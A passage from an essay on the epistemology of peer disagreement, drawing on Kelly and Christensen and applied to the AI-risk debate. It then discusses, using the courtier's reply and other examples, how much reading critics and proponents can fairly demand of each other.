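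Thomas Kelly (2010) rejects the idea that peers who disagree must always move to the midpoint between their views. Christensen discusses an example of Kelly's in which two peers, Right and Wrong, study the same evidence. Right concludes that a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and Wrong says 80%. The evidence supports 20%. If they give each other's views equal weight, both end up at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far, since only one of them made a mistake. He thinks the original evidence still counts, so Right should end up below 50%.

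In the earlier example, a person who started with no view of the argument ended up 75% sure that the critic who rejected it hadn't read it. A person who starts out 95% sure that the argument is sound will end up 86% sure, because they expect few careful readers to reject it. The extra 11 points come entirely from the person's opinion of the argument, so Christensen's principle rules them out. On a view like Kelly's, they might be justified if the evidence really did support being 95% sure.

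On Kelly's view, a proponent or critic who has reasoned correctly about AI may count the other's error against them. Feeling sure of having reasoned well isn't enough, and both sides feel sure. Kelly also accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence and should usually move people some way towards agnosticism. So even a proponent who is right can't ignore informed critics, and being right about AI risk doesn't show that a particular critic hasn't read the arguments.

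Another of Kelly's examples should worry people who mostly discuss AI with those who share their views. One peer thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and another thinks it is 90% likely, but the evidence supports only 20%. They compromise on 80%. Kelly doubts that compromising is enough to make their belief rational, and Christensen agrees. The peers may have responded properly to each other's opinions, but they still misread the evidence.

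People who haven't taken a side are in a different position from either peer. Christensen says that an outsider who has the original evidence and hears from both Right and Wrong should end up below 50%, because the two opinions largely cancel out, leaving the evidence. If well-informed people disagree about AI risk, an outsider has more reason to look at the arguments themselves.

### How much a critic should have to read

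In 2006 the biologist P. Z. Myers coined a popular name for the complaint that a critic must read more before objecting, the "courtier's reply". Reviewers had accused Richard Dawkins of attacking religion in *The God Delusion* without knowing enough theology. Myers imagined a courtier from "The Emperor's New Clothes" scolding Dawkins for not having studied learned works on the emperor's boots and hat. Someone who says the emperor is naked doesn't need to read those works, because they all assume he is wearing clothes.

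Some demands on critics of AI risk deserve this answer. For example, a critic who doubts that AI can ever become very powerful doesn't need to study coherent extrapolated volition, because a proposal about what such an AI should aim at doesn't address the doubt. But a critic who asks why a machine would want power can't dismiss Bostrom's paper on instrumental convergence this way, because the paper is about exactly that question.

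Rao's comparison with ghosts is structured much like Myers's joke. If "superintelligence" is nonsense, there is little point in reading about what a superintelligence would do. But Bostrom defined intelligence by what a machine can do, without mentioning what it is like to be one. This definition takes a few minutes to read and bears directly on Rao's objection, though he could still argue that it fails.

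Academics make similar demands of each other. A critic had examined *Escape from Freedom*, the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's best-known book, as an independent work of theory. McLaughlin (2007) replied that, without the context of Fromm's career, the critic "misses the core point of the book". The critic answered that McLaughlin never said what the core point was. He also noticed that McLaughlin had himself complained about people who protect fashionable theories by appealing to a full context that nobody could master. McLaughlin did make one claim that readers could check, which was that the book was weak historical sociology and therefore a poor test of the critic's method. In effect, he was accusing the critic of choosing a weak man, and he could have supported that by naming a stronger text.

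A proponent who asks a critic to read something should give the whole reading list at the start. Otherwise the proponent can always add another essay, and the critic can never finish. Once the institute's sceptics had done their assigned readings, proponents could no longer fairly say that the sceptics hadn't read enough. Proponents might be justified in assigning more reading if a critic raises a new objection, but not if the critic repeats the old one and is still unconvinced.

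The reading should also address the premise that the critic disputes, and whoever recommends it should be able to explain roughly how. A commenter on *Rejecting Anthropomorphic Bias*, a LessWrong post by a critic of AI fears, came fairly close to this. The commenter said the critic was free to disagree with the site's consensus but should show some familiarity with the reasons for it. To explain why an AI might not adopt a cooperative philosophy, the commenter offhandedly suggested "correct heaps", apparently meaning Yudkowsky's short parable about creatures who care only about piling pebbles into heaps of the right size. The parable illustrates the orthogonality thesis and takes a few minutes to read. Telling the critic to read LessWrong would have been useless.

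How much a critic should read also depends on what they are trying to do. Someone asking a question on a forum may need only a link and a sentence of explanation, but someone who writes a book chapter declaring the fear of AI baseless should have read the main arguments for it, including replies to the chapter's objections.

Critics who tell proponents to read more should follow the same rules. Pinker accuses proponents of neglecting subjects such as evolutionary biology and the history of technology, but these are so broad that a proponent could study them for years without learning which premise Pinker thinks they undermine. If he named a particular finding and the premise it contradicts, proponents could look up the finding and answer him.
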